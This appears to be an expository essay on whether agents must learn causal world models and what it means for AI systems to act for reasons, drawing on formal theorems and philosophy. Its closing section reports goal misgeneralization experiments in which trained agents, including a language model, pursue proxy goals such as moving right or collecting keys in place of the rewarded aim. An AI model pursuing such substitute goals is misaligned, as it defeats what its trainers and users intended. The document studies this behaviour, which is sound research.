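Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model. A causal model is a diagram of which variables affect which, together with the probabilities that describe each effect. Unlike a table of correlations, it can be used to work out what would happen if someone changed one of the variables.

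The agent faces a decision task in which it may observe some of the variables in its environment and then makes a decision. A numerical score, called the utility, depends on the decision and on some of the variables. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing a decision given what it observes. The task must be one where no single policy is best in every environment, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to.

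The environment then shifts. The shift may be what Richens and Everitt call a local intervention, which replaces a variable's value with one that depends only on the old value. For example, it might fix the variable, add a constant to it, or swap yes and no. The shift may also be a mixture, in which one of several interventions is chosen at random. The agent is told what the shift is but can't practise in the new conditions. Telling the agent makes its task easier, so it would need at least the same knowledge if it had to discover the shift itself.

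Regret is the expected utility that the agent loses compared with the best policy for the shifted environment. If the regret is zero under every mixture of local interventions, then for almost all decision tasks the agent's policies determine the complete causal model of the variables that affect the utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable changes how widely the utility varies without changing its average. If the regret is at most a small amount δ, the policies determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may omit weak causal links.

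Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. This holds for any utility that depends on the same variables, so a model learned for one task would also work for others.

### How to read a model off a policy

The proof works by finding the point at which an agent's decision changes. In an invented medical example that follows the same steps, an agent has to say whether a patient has a fever without examining the patient. It scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An observer knows the scoring and can see what the agent says under any shift, but doesn't know how infection and fever are related.

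1. The observer considers a shift in which every patient has an infection. The agent says "fever".
2. The observer finds another shift that makes the opposite answer best. Here, every patient has an infection but a drug keeps everyone's temperature normal. The agent says "no fever".
3. The observer mixes the two. The first shift happens with probability q, and otherwise the second does. The agent knows q but not which shift happened.
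4. The observer raises q from zero. The agent's answer switches from "no fever" to "fever" when q reaches 0.625.
5. At that point the two answers must be equally good, so the chance of fever is one half. Fever occurs only under the first shift. If p is the probability that an infected patient has a fever, then 0.625 × p = 0.5, and p is 0.8.

The observer repeats the search for patients without infections and finds that 10% of them have a fever. Since giving patients an infection changes how often they have a fever, infection causes fever. Records of ordinary patients could not have shown this, because infection and fever would be correlated whichever one caused the other. The observer then searches again with infections left at their natural rate, finds that 31% of patients have a fever, and can calculate from this that 30% have an infection.

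If the agent is allowed a regret of up to 0.1 in expected score, it can switch anywhere between q = 0.5625 and q = 0.6875. The observer can then only estimate that p is between 73% and 89%.

Richens and Everitt turned their proof into an algorithm and tested it on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables. They describe the theorem as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. Their theorem avoids the problem of the stuck heater, because the best response changes between shifts and a constant response can't have low regret under all of them.

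### How large the set of shifts must be

The theorem requires success under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including variables the agent can't observe. A variable with two values has four local interventions: leaving it alone, swapping the values, or fixing it at either one. Ten such variables have 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million, not counting mixtures. No real system has faced anything close to a complete test of this kind in a complicated environment.

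Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To assess their risks well from the first day, she plausibly has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases affect their symptoms. But a doctor who manages well on three wards may have learned a separate set of rules for each, so her success doesn't show that she would manage on every possible ward. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer shifts has still learned some causal knowledge, though its model is less complete.

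The theorem also doesn't cover the thermostat, because it assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change anything in the environment that affects the utility. A diagnosis meets this condition, since a patient's temperature doesn't depend on what the doctor says about it, but heating a room doesn't, since it changes the room's temperature. Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs and expect to be able to remove it. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a follow-up paper whose title claims that the result holds "even under mediation", which means in tasks where the decision affects the utility through the environment.

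The agent in the theorem also decides only once and can't correct its decision, whereas the thermostat can start with the wrong amount of heat and adjust it. So the theorem doesn't conflict with the thermostat's success in an unfamiliar house.

### Many goals in one environment

A system can also be flexible by reaching many different goals in the same environment. In Kelley's terms, Richens and Everitt's theorem is about circumstantial robustness, while a theorem about varied goals is about something closer to content sensitivity. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about varied goals in *General agents contain world models*.

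Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each action leads from one state to the next with a fixed probability, and the agent sees which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if it reaches every goal up to that depth at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can then estimate it from the agent's policy with an error of at most

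√(2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ))).

The proof again relies on a switch in the agent's choice. Suppose a robot stands before a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes and swings shut afterwards. An observer lets it either step left and try to have the door open at most r times in ten pushes, or step right and try to have it open more than r times. When r is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, so a good agent steps right. When r is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it steps left. From this switch, the observer can tell that the door opens on roughly 65% to 74% of pushes. With a hundred pushes, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

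Greater goal depth can make up for a high failure rate. For the door, an agent 90% as successful as the best possible one on goals of depth 101 gives an estimate within 0.07 of the true value. An agent only 10% as successful as the best possible one gives an equally close estimate if the goals have depth 1,001.

Richens and colleagues proved, however, that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must reach in one step even though its policy reveals nothing definite about the probabilities. It needs to know only which action is most likely to work. The same can be true of an agent with only a few longer goals. In an example from *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), an agent has to reach either end of a row of states and then jump back to the middle. Its best policy depends only on whether moving left or right is more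 reliable, not on how reliable either is.

Cifuentes extended the theorem to environments that the agent only partly observes and to agents that choose partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. Randomness makes the observer's estimates less accurate but doesn't remove the need for the information. His version also requires the agent to succeed at fewer goals.

Adapting to new environments takes more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one. Richens and colleagues show this with an example in which one variable causes another and the two change together. To plan for any goal in that environment, an agent needs to know only how its actions change the two variables jointly. It doesn't need to know which variable causes the other until somebody interferes with one of them. A system could therefore reach a great many goals in one environment and still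 fail when that environment changes.

Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover the environment's probabilities from these agents with a low average error, which fell as the agents could handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on perfect reliability, though 20 states is very few compared with a house or a hospital ward.

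### A recoverable model and a used one

Both theorems show that an observer can work out a model from the agent's policy, but they don't show whether the agent itself works anything out. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

In the fever example, an agent could follow the rule "say fever if q is above 0.625" without containing anything that represents infections or calculates their effects. The observer can calculate the probability 0.8 from 0.625, but the agent doesn't need to. Similarly, the robot could have a table with the entries "step right" if r is below 7 and "step left" otherwise. The information in the table is equivalent to knowledge of the door, but the robot only looks up an entry. A world model is defined as something from which the system can work out the results of its actions, so neither agent needs to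 have one.

The usual answer is that such tables would soon become too large. Five pushes of the door can turn out in 32 ways, and there are more than four billion sets of those outcomes, each of which could be a goal. An agent with limited memory that can reach any of them must have something more compact than a list, and a world model is an obvious candidate. This is a good argument about agents that are so general, but it relies on limits to memory, which are not part of the theorems. The proof for general agents requires success at only a small set of n goals, and a table for those would be short.

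An agent can also have a world model that an observer can't recover from its behaviour, for instance because it understands its environment but plans badly. The agent's model may also be wrong. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent performs well according to a model but badly in the real environment, the model must give the wrong probability for at least one step.

Finding out whether a system uses a model requires looking inside it, changing the part that seems to represent something, and seeing whether its actions change to match. If an engineer lowered the robot's estimate of the door from 70% to 40%, a robot that used the estimate would choose differently for every goal that involved the door. If the robot instead looked up each choice in a separate table entry, changing one entry would leave the other choices the same.

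### When feedback can replace prediction

The thermostat doesn't need to predict anything because the room can get slightly cold before it responds. Some disturbances can't be corrected after they take effect. Conant and Ashby treat shooting a pheasant as an act of regulation, with disturbances that include the bird's angle and the wind. The hunter can't correct the shot after firing, so if the bird flies at 15 metres per second and the shot takes a tenth of a second to arrive, he has to aim 1.5 metres ahead of it. The agents in Richens and Everitt's theorem also can't correct an action once they have taken it, which is why they need the information that a model contains.

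Delay can have the same effect even when a system keeps receiving feedback. Suppose a greenhouse heater takes an hour to warm up, and on a clear night the greenhouse cools by 4 °C an hour. If the thermostat switches the heater on at 3 °C, the temperature will fall to −1 °C before any heat arrives, and the seedlings will freeze. A gardener who reads the weather forecast can switch the heater on earlier, but she could also set the thermostat to 5 °C, so that the temperature never falls below 1 °C. A safety margin can therefore replace a prediction as long as no night is much colder than she allowed for, though the margin wastes some fuel.

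A system can also respond in advance without a world model. Conant and Ashby note that when ice-cold air blows past a cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body produces heat before the blood cools. A fixed connection between cold skin and more heat could be enough, as with the heater that has a thermometer on the outside wall. The connection works as long as cold air keeps having roughly the same effect on the animal.

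Feedback helps least when a disturbance changes the effects of the system's own actions. A driver going forwards steers left to go left, but when reversing with a trailer, she has to steer right to send the trailer left. A device that applied the forward rule while reversing would increase every error it tried to correct. It could avoid this by making a small turn, detecting which way the trailer went and choosing its next turn accordingly. It would then have learned from feedback something about the effects of its actions, which is the beginning of a world model.

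The error must also indicate what to do about it. When a thermometer reads 18 °C and the set point is 20 °C, the remedy is more heat. An artificial agent that repairs programs can also get feedback by running tests after every change. But a failed test may be compatible with thousands of possible changes, most of them useless, and trying them blindly would usually take too long. The agent needs a way to tell which changes are likely to work, which could be a model of the program or a large stock of learned responses to familiar faults. Its success rate on familiar faults wouldn't show which of these it had.

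## What acting for a reason requires beyond control

An artificial agent that runs its tests, finds a fault and rewrites a line of code does much the same as a human programmer would. The programmer can usually say what the reason for the change was, but it is less clear that the agent has a reason for it, however reliably its programs work.

### Reasons why and reasons for which

Everything a machine does has an explanation, so there is always a reason why the machine did it. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, divides such explanations into two parts. A robot's programming is the structuring cause of its behaviour, and its surroundings supply the triggering cause. For a thermostat, the wiring is the structuring cause and a fall in room temperature is the triggering cause.

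A fact can explain what a robot does without being a reason for which the robot acts. Sandis gives the example of missing a lecture because he overslept. The oversleeping explains his absence, but it isn't a consideration he acted on. If he goes to see his doctor because he keeps oversleeping, he does act on it. Sandis asks whether robots can act on considerations that they take to favour what they do.

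An agent acts for a reason when it does something because of a consideration that, for the agent, counts in favour of doing it. The consideration has to help produce the behaviour, and it isn't enough for it to count in favour of the behaviour only for a designer or an owner. A cold room counts in favour of heating for the person who lives in it, but that doesn't settle whether it does so for the thermostat.

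According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard theory is that people act for reasons when certain mental states cause their actions in the right way. These states, typically a desire and a belief, must make the action sensible from the person's point of view. For example, a woman turns up the dial because she wants a warmer room and believes that this will warm it. She must also be able to use what she wants and believes as premises in working out what to do. It is difficult to say what could take the place of these beliefs and desires in thermostats and artificial agents.

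### Responses learned because of what they indicate

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning could turn a mere response into an action. As Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the theory, a type of behaviour has to meet three conditions:

1. The system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
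3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some and finds them palatable, and in time this state makes it peck. The state causes pecking because it correlates with the presence of red pellets. Dretske concludes that the state now represents the pellets and that a thought governs the bird's pecking.

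A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures and switches on the heating. But the manufacturer connected that state to the heating, so the thermostat fails the second condition. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, fails it too, because the plant didn't learn to change colour.

Dennett asked why learning should matter if evolution or design can set up the same connection. Butlin accepts Dretske's learning requirement without fully defending it, and suggests that agents need some independence from what their designers knew. That seems a good reason to exclude the thermostat, because only its designer was influenced by the fact that heaters warm cold rooms.

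Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too broad. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, assigns photographs to 1,000 categories. During its training, an algorithm compared each answer with the correct label and adjusted the network to reduce the error. Pictures of pandas came to produce a characteristic pattern of activity, and this pattern came to produce the answer "panda" because it occurred in response to pictures of pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't pursue any goal by labelling a panda correctly.

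### Learning what an action leads to

Butlin thinks AlexNet isn't an agent because its training took no account of what its answers led to. Its answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards, and its outputs affect the situations it faces later. An action that brings no immediate reward can still be the best one if it leads to rewards later.

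One method, Q-learning, helped a 2015 system called DQN to play Atari video games. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it moves this estimate by a fraction of the following difference:

R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The number γ makes later rewards count for less.

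For example, in an invented game, a player can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the round, or open a door, which earns nothing but leads to a chest worth 10 points. Opening the chest also ends the round. Suppose γ is 0.9, all the estimates start at zero, and each correction covers half the difference. When the system first opens the chest, its estimate for that action rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the difference is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so its estimate for the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so the system comes to prefer the door because of the chest behind it.

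On Butlin's view, an agent is anything that has learned to respond selectively to its inputs through a process sensitive to consequences of this sort. This definition includes DQN but excludes AlexNet and the thermostat. It also excludes language models that have learned only to predict the next word of existing texts, because their predictions during training don't affect what they read next. A model that learned from rewards over whole conversations would be different, because its replies would affect what people said to it.

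Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners have minimal agency. He also argues that reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

The game shows why searching ahead might matter. Suppose somebody empties the chest after a Q-learner's estimates have settled at 9 for the door, 10 for the chest and 1 for the coin. If it always chooses the action with the highest estimate, it will open the door for six more rounds before switching to the coin. A system that searched ahead would take the coin as soon as its model included the empty chest. The chest's contents would then figure in the choice itself, as they would for a person who thought "there's nothing in there, so I'll take the coin".

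*Agency as a functional kind*, a 2026 article, sets a similar requirement for agency itself. It identifies the essential property of an agent as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. By that standard, a plain Q-learner may not be an agent, since it estimates reward but has no model of what its actions lead to.

### What the system would do if its actions had different effects

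*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its rule for choosing actions if those actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

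Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. It goes the way it chooses with a probability of 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that knows this will choose left. It should also choose left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four, because choosing left is then the best way to end up on the right.

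Now suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments like these can reveal which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for. Their proof assumes, among other things, that agents always choose the best available policy.

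A thermostat fails this test, because with a cooling unit in place of its heater it would go on cooling a cold room.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, use the same idea to explain what it means to do things for reasons. In their example, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green, and if the grass didn't need water, he probably wouldn't water it. They add that agents need only act as if they had preferences. This is a large concession, because the test can show that a system's behaviour depends on the results of its actions, but not that those results count in favour of the actions for the system.

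### Responsiveness to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza try to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do. They ask how the process that led to a person's action would have responded to reasons for acting otherwise. They distinguish receptivity, recognising such reasons, from reactivity, acting on them.

The weakest standard requires that, in at least one possible situation, the same process would lead the person to recognise a sufficient reason to do something else and act on it. The strongest requires this in every situation where there is such a reason, so weak-willed people would fail it. Fischer and Ravizza choose a standard in between. The person must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral reasons, but needs to act on a reason to do otherwise in only one possible situation. Someone who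 would cancel a drive if fog cut visibility to exactly 50 metres, but not if it cut visibility to 40 or 30, wouldn't show an understandable pattern.

They hold the process fixed because of cases where a different process would have taken over. Suppose a woman thinks carefully and votes for a candidate. Unknown to her, a device in her brain would have made her vote the same way if she had begun to favour the other candidate. She couldn't have voted differently, but her own thinking produced the vote, and that thinking was responsive to reasons.

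The thermostat responds to a reason for heating less only in a loose sense. It heats less when the room is warmer, but it detects the temperature without recognising it as a reason for anything. Fischer and Ravizza's standard assumes that agents can recognise reasons, and whether machines can do this is in question.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, claims that current reasoning models, which are language models that work through problems in steps, are weakly reasons-responsive. If that means they meet the weakest of these standards, it shows little about how widely they respond to reasons, because a model can meet that standard by responding to a reason in just one possible situation.

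### Treating reasons as reasons

Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001) sets a stricter standard. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without considering whether running would help by getting him there in time or by letting the driver see him and wait. Butterfill calls such actions purposive but unreflective. He reserves "done for reasons" for actions that people do partly because they are aware of their reasons as reasons. Infants, dogs and rats respond to reasons, he says, "but never knowingly".

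Butterfill also asks what makes one consideration rather than another somebody's reason. Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Sarah likes lilies, and she also appreciates being given flowers of any kind, so either fact could be his reason. Philosophers Butterfill calls Mentalists say that Ashwin's state of mind, such as the belief he acts on, determines which fact it was. Those he calls Teleologists say it depends on the conditions under which his action would normally fulfil its purpose. On one version of their view, these are the conditions that explain why similar actions succeeded in the past. Butterfill thinks each group is right about one kind of purposive action.

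The Teleologists' account is much easier for a machine to satisfy. The chest explains why opening the door succeeded in earlier rounds, so it could be a Q-learner's reason for opening the door even if nothing in the system represents a chest. But this would be the kind of reason Butterfill associates with unreflective action.

A robot doesn't meet Butterfill's stricter standard just by printing an explanation of what it did. In another of his examples, Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She works out why a kiss would console him only afterwards, as she would if she were explaining somebody else's action. A robot's explanation could also be constructed afterwards and have played no part in producing the behaviour.

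Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that an animal can act for reasons of its own without this kind of reflection. On her view, it is enough that the animal can pursue the same end by different means and that its actions can be mistakes by the standard of its own ends. It doesn't have to be able to reason about every subject or be conscious of its reasons.

The disagreement is partly about words, since Butterfill's unreflective runner could meet Hurley's conditions. But Hurley's standard seems closer to the ordinary idea of acting for a reason. It would be strange to deny that the man ran for a reason just because he didn't stop to think of the bus leaving as one.

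### An argument from narrow control

If acting for a reason involves adapting to what an action achieves, a system that works only in special conditions may seem incapable of it. The argument has four steps:

1. Whoever acts for a reason acts because of what the action would achieve.
2. So the behaviour would change if the action no longer achieved it.
3. A system that succeeds only in narrow conditions does not change in this way.
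4. So it does not act for reasons.

Step 1 is not obviously true of every reason. Someone may return a book because she promised to, whether or not returning it does any good. We could count keeping the promise as something that returning the book achieves, or we could restrict the argument to reasons about what an action leads to. The restricted argument would still cover heaters and game-playing programs, because those are the reasons at issue for them.

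Step 2 doesn't account for ignorance. A man presses a light switch to see, not knowing that the power has just failed. Pressing it no longer does anything, but he still presses it for a reason. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what agents would do if they "knew" that the world worked differently. Their formal account separates changes that agents can take into account when they form their policies from later changes they don't know about.

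Habit raises a harder problem, because people sometimes know that an action no longer works and do it anyway. Suppose a woman knows that her office has moved across town, but on Monday morning she drives to the old building, and turns round only when she notices where she is. She set out for a reason, to get to work, but it is doubtful that she had a reason for turning left at the old junction.

Hurley describes learned responses that persist even when they prevent the animal from getting food. An animal that has learned to associate a place with food will keep salivating there and approaching the place, even if doing so stops the food from arriving. Rats do approach less once they associate the food with nausea, so their approach depends on how much they value the food but not on whether approaching helps them get it. Hurley cites the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson, who hold that responses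 insensitive to information about means and ends are not intentional actions.

A person can also have a second reason for the same action. Someone who walks to work to save the fare might still walk if the bus were free, because he likes the exercise. Fischer and Ravizza's method helps here. We hold fixed the thinking that actually led him to walk, which was about the fare, and ask what he would have done if the bus were free.

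A better version of step 2 is that agents who learned that an action no longer served its purpose, and who had no other reason for it, would tend to stop or do something else. "Tend to" allows for habit and weakness of will.

### Three robots at a bolted door

The mistake in step 3 is to confuse the conditions in which a system succeeds with what it does when it fails. In a hypothetical example, three robots deliver parcels through a door that opens when pushed. All three succeed when the door is unbolted and fail when it is bolted, so their operating ranges are the same.

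The repeating robot pushes the door all day. The versatile robot pushes it, pulls it, pushes harder beside the bolt, and then goes round to the side entrance, which is also locked. The quitting robot pushes twice, puts the parcel back on the shelf and delivers the parcels for another building.

Only the repeating robot behaves as step 3 predicts. Even then, we need to know what information it has. If it cannot detect whether the door has opened, it may be like the man with the light switch. If it detects that the door is still shut but this makes no difference to what it does, it fails the better version of step 2.

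The versatile robot changes its means while keeping the same end, as Hurley's agents do when they try, err and try again. It fails because it lacks the strength or a key. Similarly, a prisoner who tries every window and finds them all barred has a reason for everything he tries but no control over whether he gets out.

However, the robot's programmer may have given it a fixed list of movements for stuck doors. To find out, we could tell the robot that both doors are locked but a ground-floor window is open. A robot that only followed the list would go through all the same movements again, like the repeating robot but with a longer sequence.

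Stopping can be the sensible response, though the quitting robot seems to have even less control than the versatile one, since it doesn't try anything else. Pushing the door was worthwhile only while it might open. After that, the time was better spent on the other parcels.

Many machines stop because of simpler mechanisms. A gas boiler may shut off after a few failed attempts to light and stay off until somebody resets it. Its designer wanted to prevent unburnt gas from building up, but the boiler would shut off even if the next attempt was certain to work. If the quitting robot can detect that somebody has unbolted the door, and it then comes back with the parcel, its stopping probably depended on whether pushing would work.

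### A thermostat with unlimited heating

Controlling an outcome over a wider range of conditions need not bring a system closer to having reasons. Suppose we remove the 3,000-watt limit from the thermostat in the worked example. When it is −10 °C outdoors, the room now settles at 17 °C instead of 10 °C. At −50 °C outdoors, it settles at 13 °C, with the heater giving 9,450 watts. The range is much wider, but the thermostat still follows the same rule of 1,350 watts for every degree below 20 °C.

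The extra power would also make an installer's mistake worse. If the installer connected a cooling unit limited to 3,000 watts in place of the heater, a room that starts at 19 °C on a 10 °C day would cool to −10 °C. Without the limit, the room would keep getting colder, because each further drop in temperature would make the thermostat increase the cooling.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett gives a reason why more power doesn't help. We could say that a thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68 °F (20 °C), or that its switch closes at 66 °F and opens at 70 °F. The second description covers all the same behaviour without mentioning a goal, so Bennett thinks it should replace the first.

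Bennett holds that explanations by beliefs and desires are legitimate only when they unify behaviour that no single mechanical generalisation covers. He calls this the unity condition and treats it as a matter of degree. An animal satisfies it if it finds food by sight, smell or sound and gets it by running, digging, swimming or keeping still. A heating system that closed the curtains, shut the doors and asked somebody to light a fire when its boiler failed would satisfy the condition better than the unlimited thermostat, even if it kept the room colder.

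The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that this condition rules out intentional explanations for a creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett accepts that result if the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus. But he says that if it responds to a wide variety of clues, it satisfies the condition.

Variety alone doesn't seem to be enough. A machine could have thousands of separate responses to different clues and keep producing each response after that response had stopped working. The heating system with the curtains comes closer to having reasons only if it would leave the curtains open when closing them made the room colder.

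### Reasons confined to one setting

Step 4 is also too strong, because a system that fails to adapt in one setting may adapt in another. Hurley thinks that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they act for reasons in some contexts but can't use the same abilities in others. The same can be true of people. For example, a child may bargain cleverly with her brother over sweets but be unable to use the same idea in an arithmetic problem about sweets.

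A chess program that searches ahead could be an example of an artificial system that acts for reasons. It moves a knight to a square from which it can attack the queen, but it might choose a different move if a pawn guarded that square. It can do nothing if the board falls off the table. If it acts for reasons at all, it does so only within chess, but whether a pawn guards the square is no less relevant to its choice because of that narrow range.

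### Adapting in training and adapting in use

Butlin's account and Kenton and colleagues' test also give different results for the chess program. Suppose programmers wrote the rules of chess into the program and it never learns. If they changed how knights move and updated the program's rules to match, it would immediately choose different moves, so it seems to pass Kenton and colleagues' test. Butlin denies that planning with a model supplied by a programmer is enough for agency, because such planning doesn't involve learning.

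They also disagree about a Q-learner whose training has ended. Its estimates no longer change, so if somebody empties the chest, the learner will open the door in every round from then on.

| System in use | An agent for Butlin? | An agent for Kenton and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No |
| Chess program with rules from its programmers | No | Apparently yes |
| Q-learner after training | Yes | No |
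| System that learns a model, keeps it up to date and plans with it | Yes | Yes |

Butlin counts the trained Q-learner as an agent because its outputs still result from a process that was sensitive to consequences. He accepts the surprising implication that a second system with identical behavior would not be an agent if engineers had used supervised learning, the method behind AlexNet, to train it to copy the Q-learner. He similarly thinks that "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, wouldn't immediately be an agent. This is hard to accept, because swampman would look for a way out of the swamp and try another path if the first was under water.

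Kenton and colleagues count the Q-learner, taken together with its training, as an agent. They treat the thermostat the same way, because designers who had known about the cooling unit would probably have built a different device. They want to detect goal-directed behaviour, and they point out that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Anyone who wants to know a system's goals therefore has a good reason to study its training.

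Adaptation in the process that created a system is a weaker reason for saying that the system acts for reasons than adaptation by the system itself. A reader commenting on an online summary of DeepMind's paper *Discovering Agents* objected that most people think of agents as physical systems and would find it counterintuitive to include the process of creation. The thermostat raises a further difficulty because the people who would have adapted its design are already agents with their own reasons.

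MacDermott and colleagues say that adaptation can happen at different speeds. Someone who feels cold can put on a coat at once, whereas a species may need many generations to evolve warmer fur. The person puts on the coat for a reason, but an individual fox doesn't grow its fur for a reason, even though the warmth of fur helps explain why foxes have it. If training is like evolution, it gives us a reason why the Q-learner opens the door, but not a reason for which the Q-learner opens it.

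Training is closer to forming a habit in one respect, since the system that now acts is the same one that received the rewards. But the woman who drove to her old office could notice her mistake and turn round, while the trained Q-learner can't do anything similar when it finds the chest empty. So training alone doesn't seem to be enough for acting for a reason. Information about what an action would achieve has to be able to affect the choice when the system acts.

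A system can act for a reason without changing in any lasting way. A person who can no longer form new memories can still see that a door is bolted and go round to another one. Similarly, users can teach a language model some things in a prompt even when the numbers it learned in training no longer change, as MacDermott and colleagues note. If a user tells the model that a command that used to save files now deletes them, it might stop using the command. To find out whether it stops because of what the command now does, rather than because the message contains a word like "deletes", we would have to vary the message and the effects of the command separately.

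## What experiments on artificial agents show

An artificial agent that misses a target may have aimed at it but lacked the ability to reach it or acted on a false belief. It may also never have aimed at that target, or have aimed at something else and reached it. A success rate counts all of these as failures, so researchers have had to find other ways to tell them apart.

### The coin at the end of the level

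In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

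Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities outside its training conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded. They contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

During training, the agent got the coin in exactly the runs where it reached the end, so success rates from those levels could not have shown which outcome it controlled. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still reached the end reliably but no longer reliably got the coin. The two outcomes therefore had different operating ranges even during training.

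The agent still picked up many coins. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a similarly trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar check by working out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents did somewhat better than that even when the coin had always been at the end in training, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

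The agent could get through the levels, so it didn't miss the coins for lack of ability. It is harder to tell whether it had a different aim or none. To find out what attracted it, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it each time, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. The agent also had a component that estimated how much reward was still to come. That estimate was highest just before the wall, so this component and the one that chose the agent's moves had learned different substitutes for the coin.

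An agent that tends to move right could be pursuing a goal or following a fixed rule. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable the agent's path is under each explanation. They tried this on a small grid, where a path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. That probability was 0.07 for the path of an agent that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere. The method requires a list of possible goals and rules, with a prior probability for each, and the researchers say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

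More varied training helped only when it separated the coin from the end of the level. The game already generated levels with many different obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always at the end. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

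In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each one. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself rather than only as a means of opening chests.

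### A key that opens nothing

A language model agent gets its target in words, so an experimenter can change the task without retraining the agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model from OpenAI. They showed it a text drawing of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time.

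The model did about as well on rotated or reflected grids, and when the start and goal were swapped. This is some evidence against a fixed habit such as heading right. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a key on it. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the instruction. If so, the model had the aim it was given but also a weaker tendency to pursue keys.

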